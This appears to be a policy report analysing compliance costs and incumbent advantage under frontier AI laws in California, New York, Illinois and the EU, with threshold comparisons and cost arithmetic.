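# Compliance costs and incumbent advantage in frontier AI regulation

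## Four ways to oversee frontier AI and the costs they create

Frontier AI regulation consists of enacted and proposed laws that govern companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since September 2025, and members of Congress have introduced several bills. Complying takes developers money and time, and people disagree about who bears the burden. Critics often argue that the rules shelter large, established companies from competition. Defenders answer that the rules reach only companies so well funded that the cost hardly matters to them. Neither argument is likely to hold for every bill, because a duty to publish a document affects developers very differently from a duty to wait for a government permit.

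### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, places frontier models at the top of a larger class called foundation models. Foundation models take a great deal of data and computation to build and can power many different applications. The research group Epoch AI uses a more specific definition in its *Data on AI Models*, where a frontier model is one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it came out.

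Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. Legislators use it because it roughly tracks capability and expense. A law's coverage threshold is the level of compute, spending or revenue above which its duties apply, and the compute figure is usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. When 10^26 FLOP first came up as a legal threshold in 2023, it corresponded to about $100 million in training costs, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten companies operating at this scale in the United States, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. With so few companies, an average compliance cost can be very misleading because one unusual company shifts it.

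### The four regimes

A transparency duty requires a developer to publish or file safety policies, model reports and incident reports, but not to get anyone's approval. The usual example is California's S.B. 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should begin with mandated transparency because detailed technical rules would soon fall behind the technology. But a developer can comply by honestly describing a poor safety policy. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that no existing law requires a developer's practices to be adequate to the risk.

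A safety case goes further by requiring the developer to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from hazardous industries. Operators of offshore oil installations in British waters, for instance, have had to submit safety cases to a regulator since the 1990s. American frontier AI law has no close equivalent. The nearest may be Illinois's S.B. 315, which, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains, requires third-party evaluation of models. Under the bill, an outsider reviews the evidence, but the developer does not have to prove that the model is safe.

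Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI advocated this for powerful models in 2023. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* instead proposes that government be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft with a similar power. A power to block differs from licensing because the developer can proceed unless officials act. Under the bill summarised in Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), officials would license the independent organisations that verify developers' work, but the models themselves would need no licence. IAPP's *A view from DC* also distinguishes a bipartisan bill that relies on private audits after training from a licensing regime, because the bill gives no agency a veto over release.

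Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States acquired licensing in 2026 without passing a law. An executive order of June 2 expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access, and OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 in limited preview at the government's request. Although the label "licensing" is open to dispute, OpenAI was in much the same position as a licence applicant in terms of cost.

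A prescriptive rule names the specific safeguard or procedure a developer must use. One of the best-known examples is the provision for the full shutdown of models in California's S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. CSIS finds no such provision in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Economists' standard objection to prescriptive rules is that they prevent developers from using cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety. A performance standard avoids that problem by fixing the result and leaving the method open.

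Real bills mix these regimes. S.B. 1047 combined its shutdown provision with safety plans and a duty of reasonable care. A single cost estimate for such a bill would be too coarse, so an assessor has to estimate the cost of each duty separately.

### What the costs consist of

Governments have been estimating compliance costs for decades, and their categories mostly carry over to AI. The most visible category is administrative work, which includes writing reports, keeping records and answering a regulator's questions. Much of this may be cheap for a large developer. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own operations.

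Changing the product or security creates a different kind of cost, because the developer has to do something new rather than just describe what it does. It might hire security engineers, restrict who can access the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or add a safeguard that slows the model. The OECD (2014) calls these substantive compliance costs.

Delay is harder to handle. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) counts unnecessary waiting as a "hassle cost" and says most impact assessments omit this category because it is not well defined. That omission may be tolerable for a rule about window glazing, but it is a serious gap for frontier AI, where a model can lose its lead over rivals within months. GPT-5.6 went into limited preview on June 26, 2026, and Axios reported the government's go-ahead for a broad launch on July 8. Twelve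 days is short, but a formal regime could take much longer, and better tools would not necessarily shorten the wait. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI will do a growing share of compliance work, but makes an exception for requirements that take a fixed amount of time, such as a mandatory six-month wait before a developer may distribute a model's weights.

Legal uncertainty costs companies money even when the rule turns out to be harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a compute threshold leaves open, such as whether the computation that generates synthetic training data counts, and whether a developer counts the repeated part twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. Different states could answer differently, and regulators who suspect companies of staying just under the threshold may start auditing their training practices.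 An unpublished rule is worse because outsiders cannot check what it requires. The federal framework for frontier models, reportedly final in August 2026, remained secret.

The final cost is the research or product that the same engineers would otherwise have worked on, which is easy to count twice. An assessor who has already counted an engineer's salary should add only the extra value of the alternative work. The OECD therefore treats opportunity cost as another way of valuing the same resources, not as a separate cost. Licence fees can also be counted twice. Developers pay them, but they mostly shift the government's administrative costs onto industry, so a total for society should include those costs only once.

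### Incremental cost

For all of these costs, only the incremental amount matters, which is what the developer spends beyond what it would have spent without the rule. In an OECD example, a rule requires firms that already file four reports a year to file twelve, at $200 each. The rule costs each firm $1,600 a year for the eight extra reports, not the $2,400 that all twelve cost.

Suppose a laboratory already spends $2 million a year writing and publishing a safety policy. (The figures here and in the next few paragraphs are invented to show the arithmetic.) If a new law requires it to publish one in a format that adds $100,000 of legal review, that is its only incremental cost. A newcomer with no policy pays the full cost of writing and publishing one. The same requirement can therefore cost an incumbent, meaning a developer already established at the frontier, far less than its challenger,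 even before accounting for differences in revenue.

The cost of a rule should be measured against what the laboratory would have done in future without it, which may differ from what it does today. According to ARI, all three leading developers have retreated from or found ways around safety commitments of their own in the past two years. A law that makes a company keep a policy it would have dropped costs more than the legal review. Two biases also make a rule look cheaper than it is. The OECD warns that businesses with unusually good practices tend to dominate government consultations, and that regulators have their own reasons to prefer low estimates.

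### Burden share

To compare developers of different sizes, divide the incremental cost by what the developer has to spend:

burden share = (F + vN) / R

F is the fixed cost per year, such as a compliance officer or a reporting system, and it stays about the same whatever the developer's size. v is the cost per model, N is the number of models the rule covers each year, and R is the developer's resources, such as annual revenue. Both F and v must include only costs that the rule adds. Suppose F is $2 million and v is $0.5 million.

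| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Resources (R) | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| Models per year (N) | 10 | 1 |
| Per-model costs (vN) | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Burden share if F were zero | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Burden share with F = $2 million | 0.7% | 2.5% |

Without the fixed cost, the two developers would bear the same share. Adding it barely changes the large developer's share but multiplies the small developer's by five. The example also narrows the gap by assuming that a company with ten times the revenue releases ten times as many models. If the large developer released only two, its share would fall to 0.3%.

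The choice of R can affect the measured burden as much as the costs do. For a start-up with $5 million in revenue and a $200 million compute budget, the small developer's bill of $2.5 million is half of revenue but only 1.25% of the budget. Revenue is the better measure for questions about profits, and investment for questions about whether anyone will fund the company. If R is the investment in a single model, the numerator should include only v and that model's share of F.

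One-off costs must be converted to annual amounts before being added to F, and those amounts depend on the time horizon. At a 5% discount rate, a $3 million set-up cost comes to about $370,000 a year over ten years, a common horizon in government assessments, and about $1.05 million a year over three years, which may be more realistic for a young AI company.

### Burden, moat and capture

Arguments about incumbent advantage often conflate three claims. The first is that small firms pay proportionally more to comply. The second is that this extra cost keeps competitors out, which makes the rule a regulatory moat. The third and strongest is that incumbents sought the rule for that reason. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules or enforcement for private benefit at public expense.

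*AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, from the free-market think tank FREOPP, notes that large companies can afford lawyers and concludes within a few sentences that regulatory complexity is "a subsidy to incumbents". Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues more narrowly that existing estimates understate the burden because they treat compliance as a variable cost. In the terms above, this is a claim about F. It is plausible, but the article's examples are laws on hiring tools in California, Colorado and New York City, which are weak evidence about rules for companies that train frontier models.

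Cost accounting can show that small firms pay proportionally more, given F, v, N and R for at least two developers, but showing that a rule protects incumbents from competition requires evidence about entry, such as companies that abandoned a plan, sold themselves or failed to raise money because of the rule. A burden share of 2.5% might deter nobody in a business where computing costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Conversely, a rule that exempts models already on the market could hold back a rich newcomer whose burden share is tiny. The European Commission lists reduced competition as an indirect cost, separate from what firms spend on compliance.

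Showing regulatory capture requires evidence of who asked for which provision, what they stood to gain, and whether the public lost by it. A company's support for regulation is not enough to settle this. Anthropic, for example, has asked for binding rules on frontier developers, including itself, with an exemption for smaller companies. A sincere belief in the danger would explain that request, but so might a wish to handicap large rivals. Capture can also produce weak rules that burden nobody and so create no barrier to entry.

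### The case for thresholds

The opposing claim is that coverage thresholds confine the burden to firms that can easily bear it. A threshold in money puts a floor under R. Anthropic, for example, proposes covering only developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The small developer in the table would pay nothing under such a rule, and a company just over the revenue line, with one model a year and the same costs, would pay 0.5% of its revenue.

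The duty then seems to favor newcomers over incumbents, contrary to the moat argument. A newcomer grows without the duty while its biggest competitors are subject to it from the start, and by the time the newcomer reaches the threshold, it has already raised enormous sums for computing power. Even a threshold based on compute alone has some of this effect, since any firm that trains at such a scale must, as *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts it, "necessarily be well-capitalized".

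That last step weakens as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, some of which may come from smaller developers. The drafters of S.B. 1047 addressed this problem by adding a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. So the claim is most persuasive for laws with thresholds for both training cost and compute, and for compliance costs that fall only on the developer. A delayed release also holds up smaller companies waiting to build on the model, even if they are exempt from the law.

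## Working out which developers a regime covers

An assessment of a frontier AI law should start with a list of the developers it covers today. A second list, for about three years from now, helps because the thresholds are fixed while computing gets cheaper and companies grow. Without these lists, it is easy to overcount by including start-ups that will never train a large enough model, or to undercount by quoting a revenue threshold and missing the duties that apply below it.

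### Thresholds and tiers

The table compares the EU's AI Act with the three American state laws. New York's RAISE Act appears twice because amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced its thresholds.

| Law | Compute test | Money test | Duties | Exemptions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lower tier: 10^23 FLOP. Upper tier: 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the AI Office | None | Lower: technical documentation, copyright policy. Upper: also model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Some relief for open-weight models | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
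| California S.B. 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Upper tier: revenue over $500 million | Lower: transparency report, incident reports. Upper: also a published safety framework and risk summaries | None for universities | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Over 10^26 FLOP, or distilled from such a model | Over $100 million in compute for the model ($5 million if distilled), and over $100 million in total | One tier: safety protocol, safeguards, incident reports, no release at unreasonable risk | Academic research at universities | 90 days after becoming law (replaced) |
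| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Upper tier: revenue over $500 million | As California, plus registration and a fee for the upper tier | Academic research at universities; the state's Empire AI consortium | January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Upper tier: revenue over $500 million | As New York, plus a yearly independent audit for the upper tier | None for universities | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |

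Under the current state laws, a developer has duties if it meets the compute test, and more duties if it also meets the revenue test. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. When it releases the model, it must publish a short report with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state about serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Its additional duties in New York include publishing and following a safety framework, and providing a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

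Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that S.B. 53's transparency report applies to every frontier developer, including smaller firms. This lighter tier is easy to overlook, and CSIS describes the law as covering only models whose developers pass the revenue test. CSIS also dates the law to January 2027, a year late. The main penalty clauses in all three states, however, cover only large frontier developers. A small developer that never published its report would break the law, but the attorney general could not use that clause to seek the $1 million penalty.

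Revenue means the combined gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates, which are companies under common control, from any source, not only AI. A tiny laboratory owned by a large retailer would therefore become a large frontier developer as soon as it started a big enough training run. An outside investor's revenue would count only if the investor controlled the laboratory.

Compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. A start-up that fine-tunes another developer's very large model probably does not become a frontier developer in New York. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January covers only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial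 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a little less explicit, but the natural reading is the same.

Geographic limits exclude almost no developers. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but a model sold nationwide meets that condition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard.

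### Who is covered now

There is little public information about training compute. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, two companies would be large frontier developers under the state laws, and the EU's upper tier would contain about eighteen models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that S.B. 53 covers five to eight companies, but it also says that no model has reached 10^26 FLOP, which Epoch's data contradict.

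The laws almost certainly cover more than two companies. Epoch estimates training compute from the outside and only for publicly known models, while the state laws also cover a developer that has started a large enough training run. Anthropic has no model on Epoch's list of three, yet its Mythos model was so capable at finding software vulnerabilities that the White House began considering government review of models before release. Either Mythos took more than 10^26 FLOP and Epoch could not establish that, or one of the most capable models of 2026 fell below the threshold. An outsider cannot easily tell which, and the two possibilities have very different implications for the threshold.

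A sensible working list for late 2026 would treat OpenAI and xAI as almost certainly covered, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft as companies to check. All six have far more than $500 million in revenue. The lighter state tier may well be empty, since none of these sources names a developer that has trained above 10^26 FLOP with less revenue than that.

Part of this guesswork should soon end. New York and Illinois both require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements from January 2027, and both must publish the names of those that have filed. No such register will cover the lighter tier, which matters most for claims about small developers.

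### Cheaper computing and the 2029 list

A fixed compute line takes in cheaper and cheaper models as the price of computing falls. If that price halves every d years, the cost of a training run of fixed size is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/d)

where C0 is the cost at the start and t is the number of years since then. For 10^26 FLOP, C0 is about $100 million in 2023.

The result depends heavily on d, and estimates of d vary depending on whether they use chip prices, cloud rental prices or the rates that large customers negotiate. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, measured cost in a workable way, using the average published price of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training. An assessor could track that price to estimate d. The table below uses assumed values, with 2.5 years as the central case because it roughly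 matches the long-run pace at which AI chips have improved in performance per dollar.

| Year | 10^26 FLOP, d = 1.5 | 10^26 FLOP, d = 2.5 | 10^26 FLOP, d = 4 | 10^25 FLOP, d = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| 2026 | $25 million | $44 million | $59 million | $4.4 million |
| 2029 | $6 million | $19 million | $35 million | $1.9 million |

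In the central case, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 will cost $19 million by 2029, which a start-up could afford after one good funding round. But developing a competitive model costs much more than its final run, because most of the experiments come earlier. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly cost about $6 million to train, but CSIS notes that it seems to have required far more computing in total. The table therefore shows when a developer could cross the threshold, but overstates how many will.

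The effect of this drift depends on the law's other criteria. Under the state laws, a start-up that crosses 10^26 FLOP in 2029 stays in the lighter tier until its revenue passes $500 million. A bank or carmaker already above that revenue enters the upper tier as soon as it trains a general-purpose model of the same size, even if AI is a trivial part of its business. The EU law has no financial threshold, so a start-up that spends $2 million on a 10^25 FLOP run in 2029 would face the same four upper-tier duties as Google.

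A $100 million cost condition, as in S.B. 1047 and the original RAISE Act, largely solves this problem because the compute needed to meet it rises as prices fall, without anyone amending the law. In the central case, $100 million buys about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and 5.3 × 10^26 in 2029. Inflation slowly lowers the threshold in real terms.

The length of the 2029 list is hard to predict. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says the number of covered companies and models, now very small, could rise rapidly by 2030. That fits Epoch AI's projection for 2030, but Epoch had also projected ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and was tracking only three in May. Undisclosed models may account for the difference, or growth may have been slower than expected. A careful assessor would use both a high and a low count in the rest of the assessment.

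### Capable models below the line

Falling computing prices push harmless models above the compute thresholds, while better training methods let capable models fall below them, because developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* gives 16 months as a typical time for algorithmic efficiency to double. At that rate, matching a 2023 model that took 10^26 FLOP would require about 2.1 × 10^25 in 2026, which is below every American threshold but above the EU's upper threshold. By 2029 it would take about 4.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU's upper threshold as well.

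The effects of the two trends multiply. With d at 2.5 years, a capability that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost about $9 million in 2026. The calculation is rough because efficiency gains have varied between tasks and model sizes, but it shows why a threshold may be a poor measure of danger even if it is a good measure of a developer's wealth.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, speeds this up because the small model acquires much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The original RAISE Act tried to address this by covering any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. CSIS suggests that DeepSeek's R1 probably prompted the provision. It would mainly have covered the smaller models of companies that were already large, because the act's duties applied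 only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small company that spent $6 million on one distilled model would not have been covered.

Reasoning models cause a different difficulty, because training compute does not measure the computation a model uses when it answers. These models work through a problem step by step before answering, and they often do better with more computing power at that stage. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding. The much smaller o1-mini, which almost certainly would have fallen outside S.B. 1047, beat many of them too. Training compute also does not reflect what happens when a developer runs dozens or hundreds of small models together on one task.

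The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites DeepSeek's models as an example of risky models outside S.B. 53. At the time, they fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold, though tests by the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is evidence that models below the threshold can have weak safeguards, but it does not establish that DeepSeek's models could cause a catastrophe, the kind of harm the state laws address.

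### Revenue and spending tests

A revenue threshold is much easier to administer than a compute threshold. Companies already count their revenue, and nobody has to decide whether a failed training run belongs in the total. But a laboratory can train a very large model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product. If such a laboratory trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would fall in the lighter tier under the state laws. It would not have to publish a transparency report until it released the model, and it would have no duty to publish a framework for the risks of using the model internally.

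The March 2026 amendments to the RAISE Act created this gap in New York. The original Act determined coverage only by how much a developer had spent on computing, so a laboratory with no revenue that spent $130 million on a training run would have had all of the Act's duties.

Revenue can also overstate a developer's ability to pay for compliance, because it does not account for costs. A company with $600 million in sales and $2 billion in costs is above the revenue threshold but relies on its investors to pay for compliance. If the aim is to exempt developers that cannot afford to comply, cash or funding raised would be a better measure for young companies, though it is harder to verify and changes with every funding round.

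### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on characteristics of the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

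One of their practical arguments is that frontier companies change more slowly than their models do, so a spending threshold needs revising less often, and legislators without technical training can follow the changes. Another is that developers constantly fine-tune and combine their systems, so a law that requires a report for each new model must define which changes are big enough to count as one. A company-based law could avoid this by requiring reports at regular intervals, with an extra one before any decision that significantly increases risk.

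The rest of the argument is that some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from the properties of any model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret that would let a rival state build powerful models, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a lapse in procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug manufacturers, whose product stays the same once it has left the factory. The comparison is persuasive for a company that runs its models as a service and changes them every few weeks, but weaker for one that publishes a model's weights, because the company's later conduct has little influence on what other people do with the model.

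A company could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, this would be conspicuous. The affiliate rule in the state laws also treats related companies as one.

A harder objection is that small developers can build dangerous models too. Newsom warned when he vetoed S.B. 1047 that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and they admit they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules.

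The disagreement depends largely on how long a dangerous capability stays expensive. If small developers can't afford it for five years, a high spending threshold covers nearly all the risk and gives governments time to prepare. If it costs $9 million after three years, as in the rough calculation above, the threshold exempts many of the developers that could produce it. Lowering the threshold would cover them but would also impose the duties on many small firms whose models are mostly harmless.

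Four hypothetical developers show how differently the tests classify the same companies. We assume that each releases a general-purpose model in both Europe and the United States, and that computing prices follow the central case.

| Developer | EU AI Act | Current state laws | RAISE Act as passed | $1 billion R&D test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in 2026: no revenue, $1.2 billion R&D, 3 × 10^26 FLOP for $130 million | Upper tier | Lighter tier | Covered | Covered |
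| Start-up in 2029: $30 million revenue, $60 million R&D, 10^26 FLOP for $19 million | Upper tier | Lighter tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bank in 2029: $20 billion revenue, $100 million AI R&D, 10^26 FLOP for $19 million | Upper tier | Upper tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Distiller in 2026: $10 million revenue, $20 million R&D, 8 × 10^24 FLOP for $3.5 million | Lower tier unless designated | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

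The current state laws treat rich laboratories and small start-ups identically, which is hard to defend on either risk or ability to pay. A legislature could fix this by placing a developer in the upper tier if it meets either a revenue test or a spending test. Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrids, in which a compute threshold triggers duties that concern the whole company, and call them a sensible intermediate step. The state laws are close to that design, since a large developer's framework must cover matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased weights.

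### Updating the thresholds

Most of these problems would matter less if someone could adjust the thresholds promptly. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer and make recommendations each year, with the first due by January 1, 2027. But the legislature has to pass a new law to change the definitions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing S.B. 53, still lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California has to make.

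Amendments to S.B. 53 raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was going through the legislature, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. They also removed a requirement that the attorney general tell the legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might be creating substantial catastrophic risk. Even with that requirement, the attorney general could not have extended the law to those developers without new legislation.

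New York's position is less clear. KPMG states that the new office in the Department of Financial Services will update the definitions. The amended Act lets the office write implementing rules, consider additional reporting requirements and recommend changes in a yearly report from 2028, but gives it no express power to change the thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the rulemaking authority broad, so the office may well add duties for developers that the Act already covers. If it tried to cover another developer by lowering the 10^26 threshold, that developer would have a good argument against it in court. Illinois's emergency management agency will include any recommended changes in a yearly report from 2029.

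The EU's system is the most flexible because the AI Office can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, which places it in the upper tier without any change in the law. The office can use this power to cover distilled and unusually efficient models. But a small developer in Europe can never be completely sure that staying under the threshold will keep it out of the upper tier. A developer in California can be sure until the legislature changes the law, though the public bears the risk that the change comes too late.

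### The EU's relief for small firms

The AI Act helps small firms mainly by making some of their duties lighter, while its compute thresholds are the same for everyone. Under its recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties, small and medium-sized developers of general-purpose models should have simplified ways to comply.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force in July 2026, as the Slovenian news site Siol reported in *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval on June 16 and described the package as help with compliance that kept the Act's main provisions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on June 29. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes of the University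 of Brighton summarises the result as later deadlines for some requirements, simpler obligations for smaller organisations, and wider bans on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has mostly given itself more time. Raposo's complaint is mainly about the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, which affect far more small companies than the rules for frontier models do. The Omnibus's relief for small firms is therefore not evidence that a small developer above 10^25 FLOP has escaped the upper tier.

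A well-funded frontier laboratory can count as a medium-sized enterprise under the EU's definition, which requires fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. Because a firm needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, a laboratory with 100 employees, no sales and a billion euros in the bank could qualify for relief, provided that no larger company owns too much of it. The American revenue test also fails to account for how much money a developer holds.

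### What a small developer can count on

Under the three state laws, a developer whose group earned no more than $500 million in the previous calendar year does not have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or pay the state's administrative fee. Developers can rely on this exemption while the laws remain in force, and it covers the duties that seem likely to cost the most. A developer that also stays below 10^26 FLOP has no duties under these laws.

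A small developer above 10^26 FLOP still has to publish a transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Falling compute prices will bring more small developers above that threshold every year. The EU has no revenue threshold to protect small developers above 10^25 FLOP. None of the state laws adjusts its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, so at 2.5% inflation the threshold would be worth about $390 million in today's money after ten years.

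Growing companies have the least protection. A developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP might double its revenue each year, from $150 million in 2026 to $300 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028. It would become a large frontier developer in all three states on January 1, 2029. Illinois would give it 90 days, until April 1, to retain an auditor, but neither the Illinois nor the New York law would give it extra time to write its safety framework. The company would have to write the framework during 2028, before it was legally a large developer and before it knew whether its sales would reach the revenue threshold.

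A sale can have the same effect with less warning. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue buys control of the developer in 2027, the developer joins the upper tier at once, because the test counts the buyer's revenue from the year before. A start-up that hopes a technology company will buy it may therefore need a framework well before its own revenue would require one, and a buyer will probably check for it before agreeing on a price.

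## Estimating the cost of transparency and incident reporting

Transparency is the easiest of the four regimes to cost because most of the work is writing documents and sending them to a state office. An assessor lists the tasks, estimates the hours for each, multiplies by an hourly rate, and subtracts the cost of anything the developer would have done without the law. The hours are hard to estimate because developers have published very little about how long this work takes them, so the available figures come from the judgement of officials or industry, or from chatbots.

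### The tasks

The table covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but not the yearly audits Illinois requires. "Large" means a developer in the upper tier, with revenue over $500 million.

| Task | Who does it | The work | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large | Explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects model weights and handles incidents, then follow the explanation | Yearly review; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
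| Model report | All; large developers add risk assessments | Publish basic facts about the model and its intended uses | Each new or substantially modified model |
| Internal-use summaries | Large | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule |
| Incident reports | All | Detect, investigate and report critical safety incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
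| Whistleblower channel | Large, in California | Let employees report dangers anonymously and keep them informed | Continuous |
| Registration and fee | Large, in New York and Illinois | File a disclosure statement and help pay for the state's oversight | In New York, renewal every two years |

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) treats the first four as the core of California's law. The model report may add almost no cost for a company that already publishes system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and risks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that a system card with the required contents satisfies the duty in California. New York has the same rule, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

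Other tasks take more work than their names suggest. A developer that redacts a trade secret from a published document has to justify the redaction where it can and keep the full version for five years. In New York's disclosure statement, a privately held company has to name everyone who owns, or in the past five years owned, at least 5% of it. A company also has to follow the framework it writes, so lawyers will want to read every sentence.

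### Asking language models for the hours

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so compliance in the first year would take the equivalent of about 0.5 to 1.4 full-time employees.

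Converting the hours to money requires a rate, and the rate turns out to matter more than the hours.

| Hourly rate | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| $56.40 | $60,000 to $158,000 | $16,000 to $90,000 |
| $150 | $160,500 to $421,500 | $42,000 to $240,000 |
| $500 | $535,000 to $1,405,000 | $140,000 to $800,000 |

The lowest rate is a blend of wages for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers that economists working for California used to estimate the cost of privacy rules. The middle rate is close to the $148 an hour that cybersecurity consultants charge, according to a crowdsourced database. The highest is an assumed rate for a laboratory that gives the work to senior researchers and outside lawyers, which seems realistic for at least the risk assessments. Even at that rate, the highest cost estimate is less than 0.3% of the $500 million in revenue at which the upper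 tier begins.

Rinehart's estimate of hours is for a law that never took effect. He wrote in June 2025 about a bill that he described as requiring regular third-party audits and forbidding the release of unreasonably risky models. The March 2026 amendments left New York with neither requirement, but they added the quarterly summaries, the registration and the fee. His hours are probably too high for the paperwork that remains, though nobody can say by how much without redoing the estimate.

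The models also estimated the hours for a generic "frontier model company", without information about what the company already does. Their estimates therefore give the total cost of compliance rather than the incremental cost, and the difference is large for a company that has published safety policies since 2023.

Rinehart takes the wide range of answers as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but the range may come more from the models than from the law, because language models often give different answers to the same question. An assessor could test this by asking each model the question 50 times and comparing the variation within each model with the variation between models. This would take an afternoon with the amended text and current models.

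### Comparing the method with official estimates

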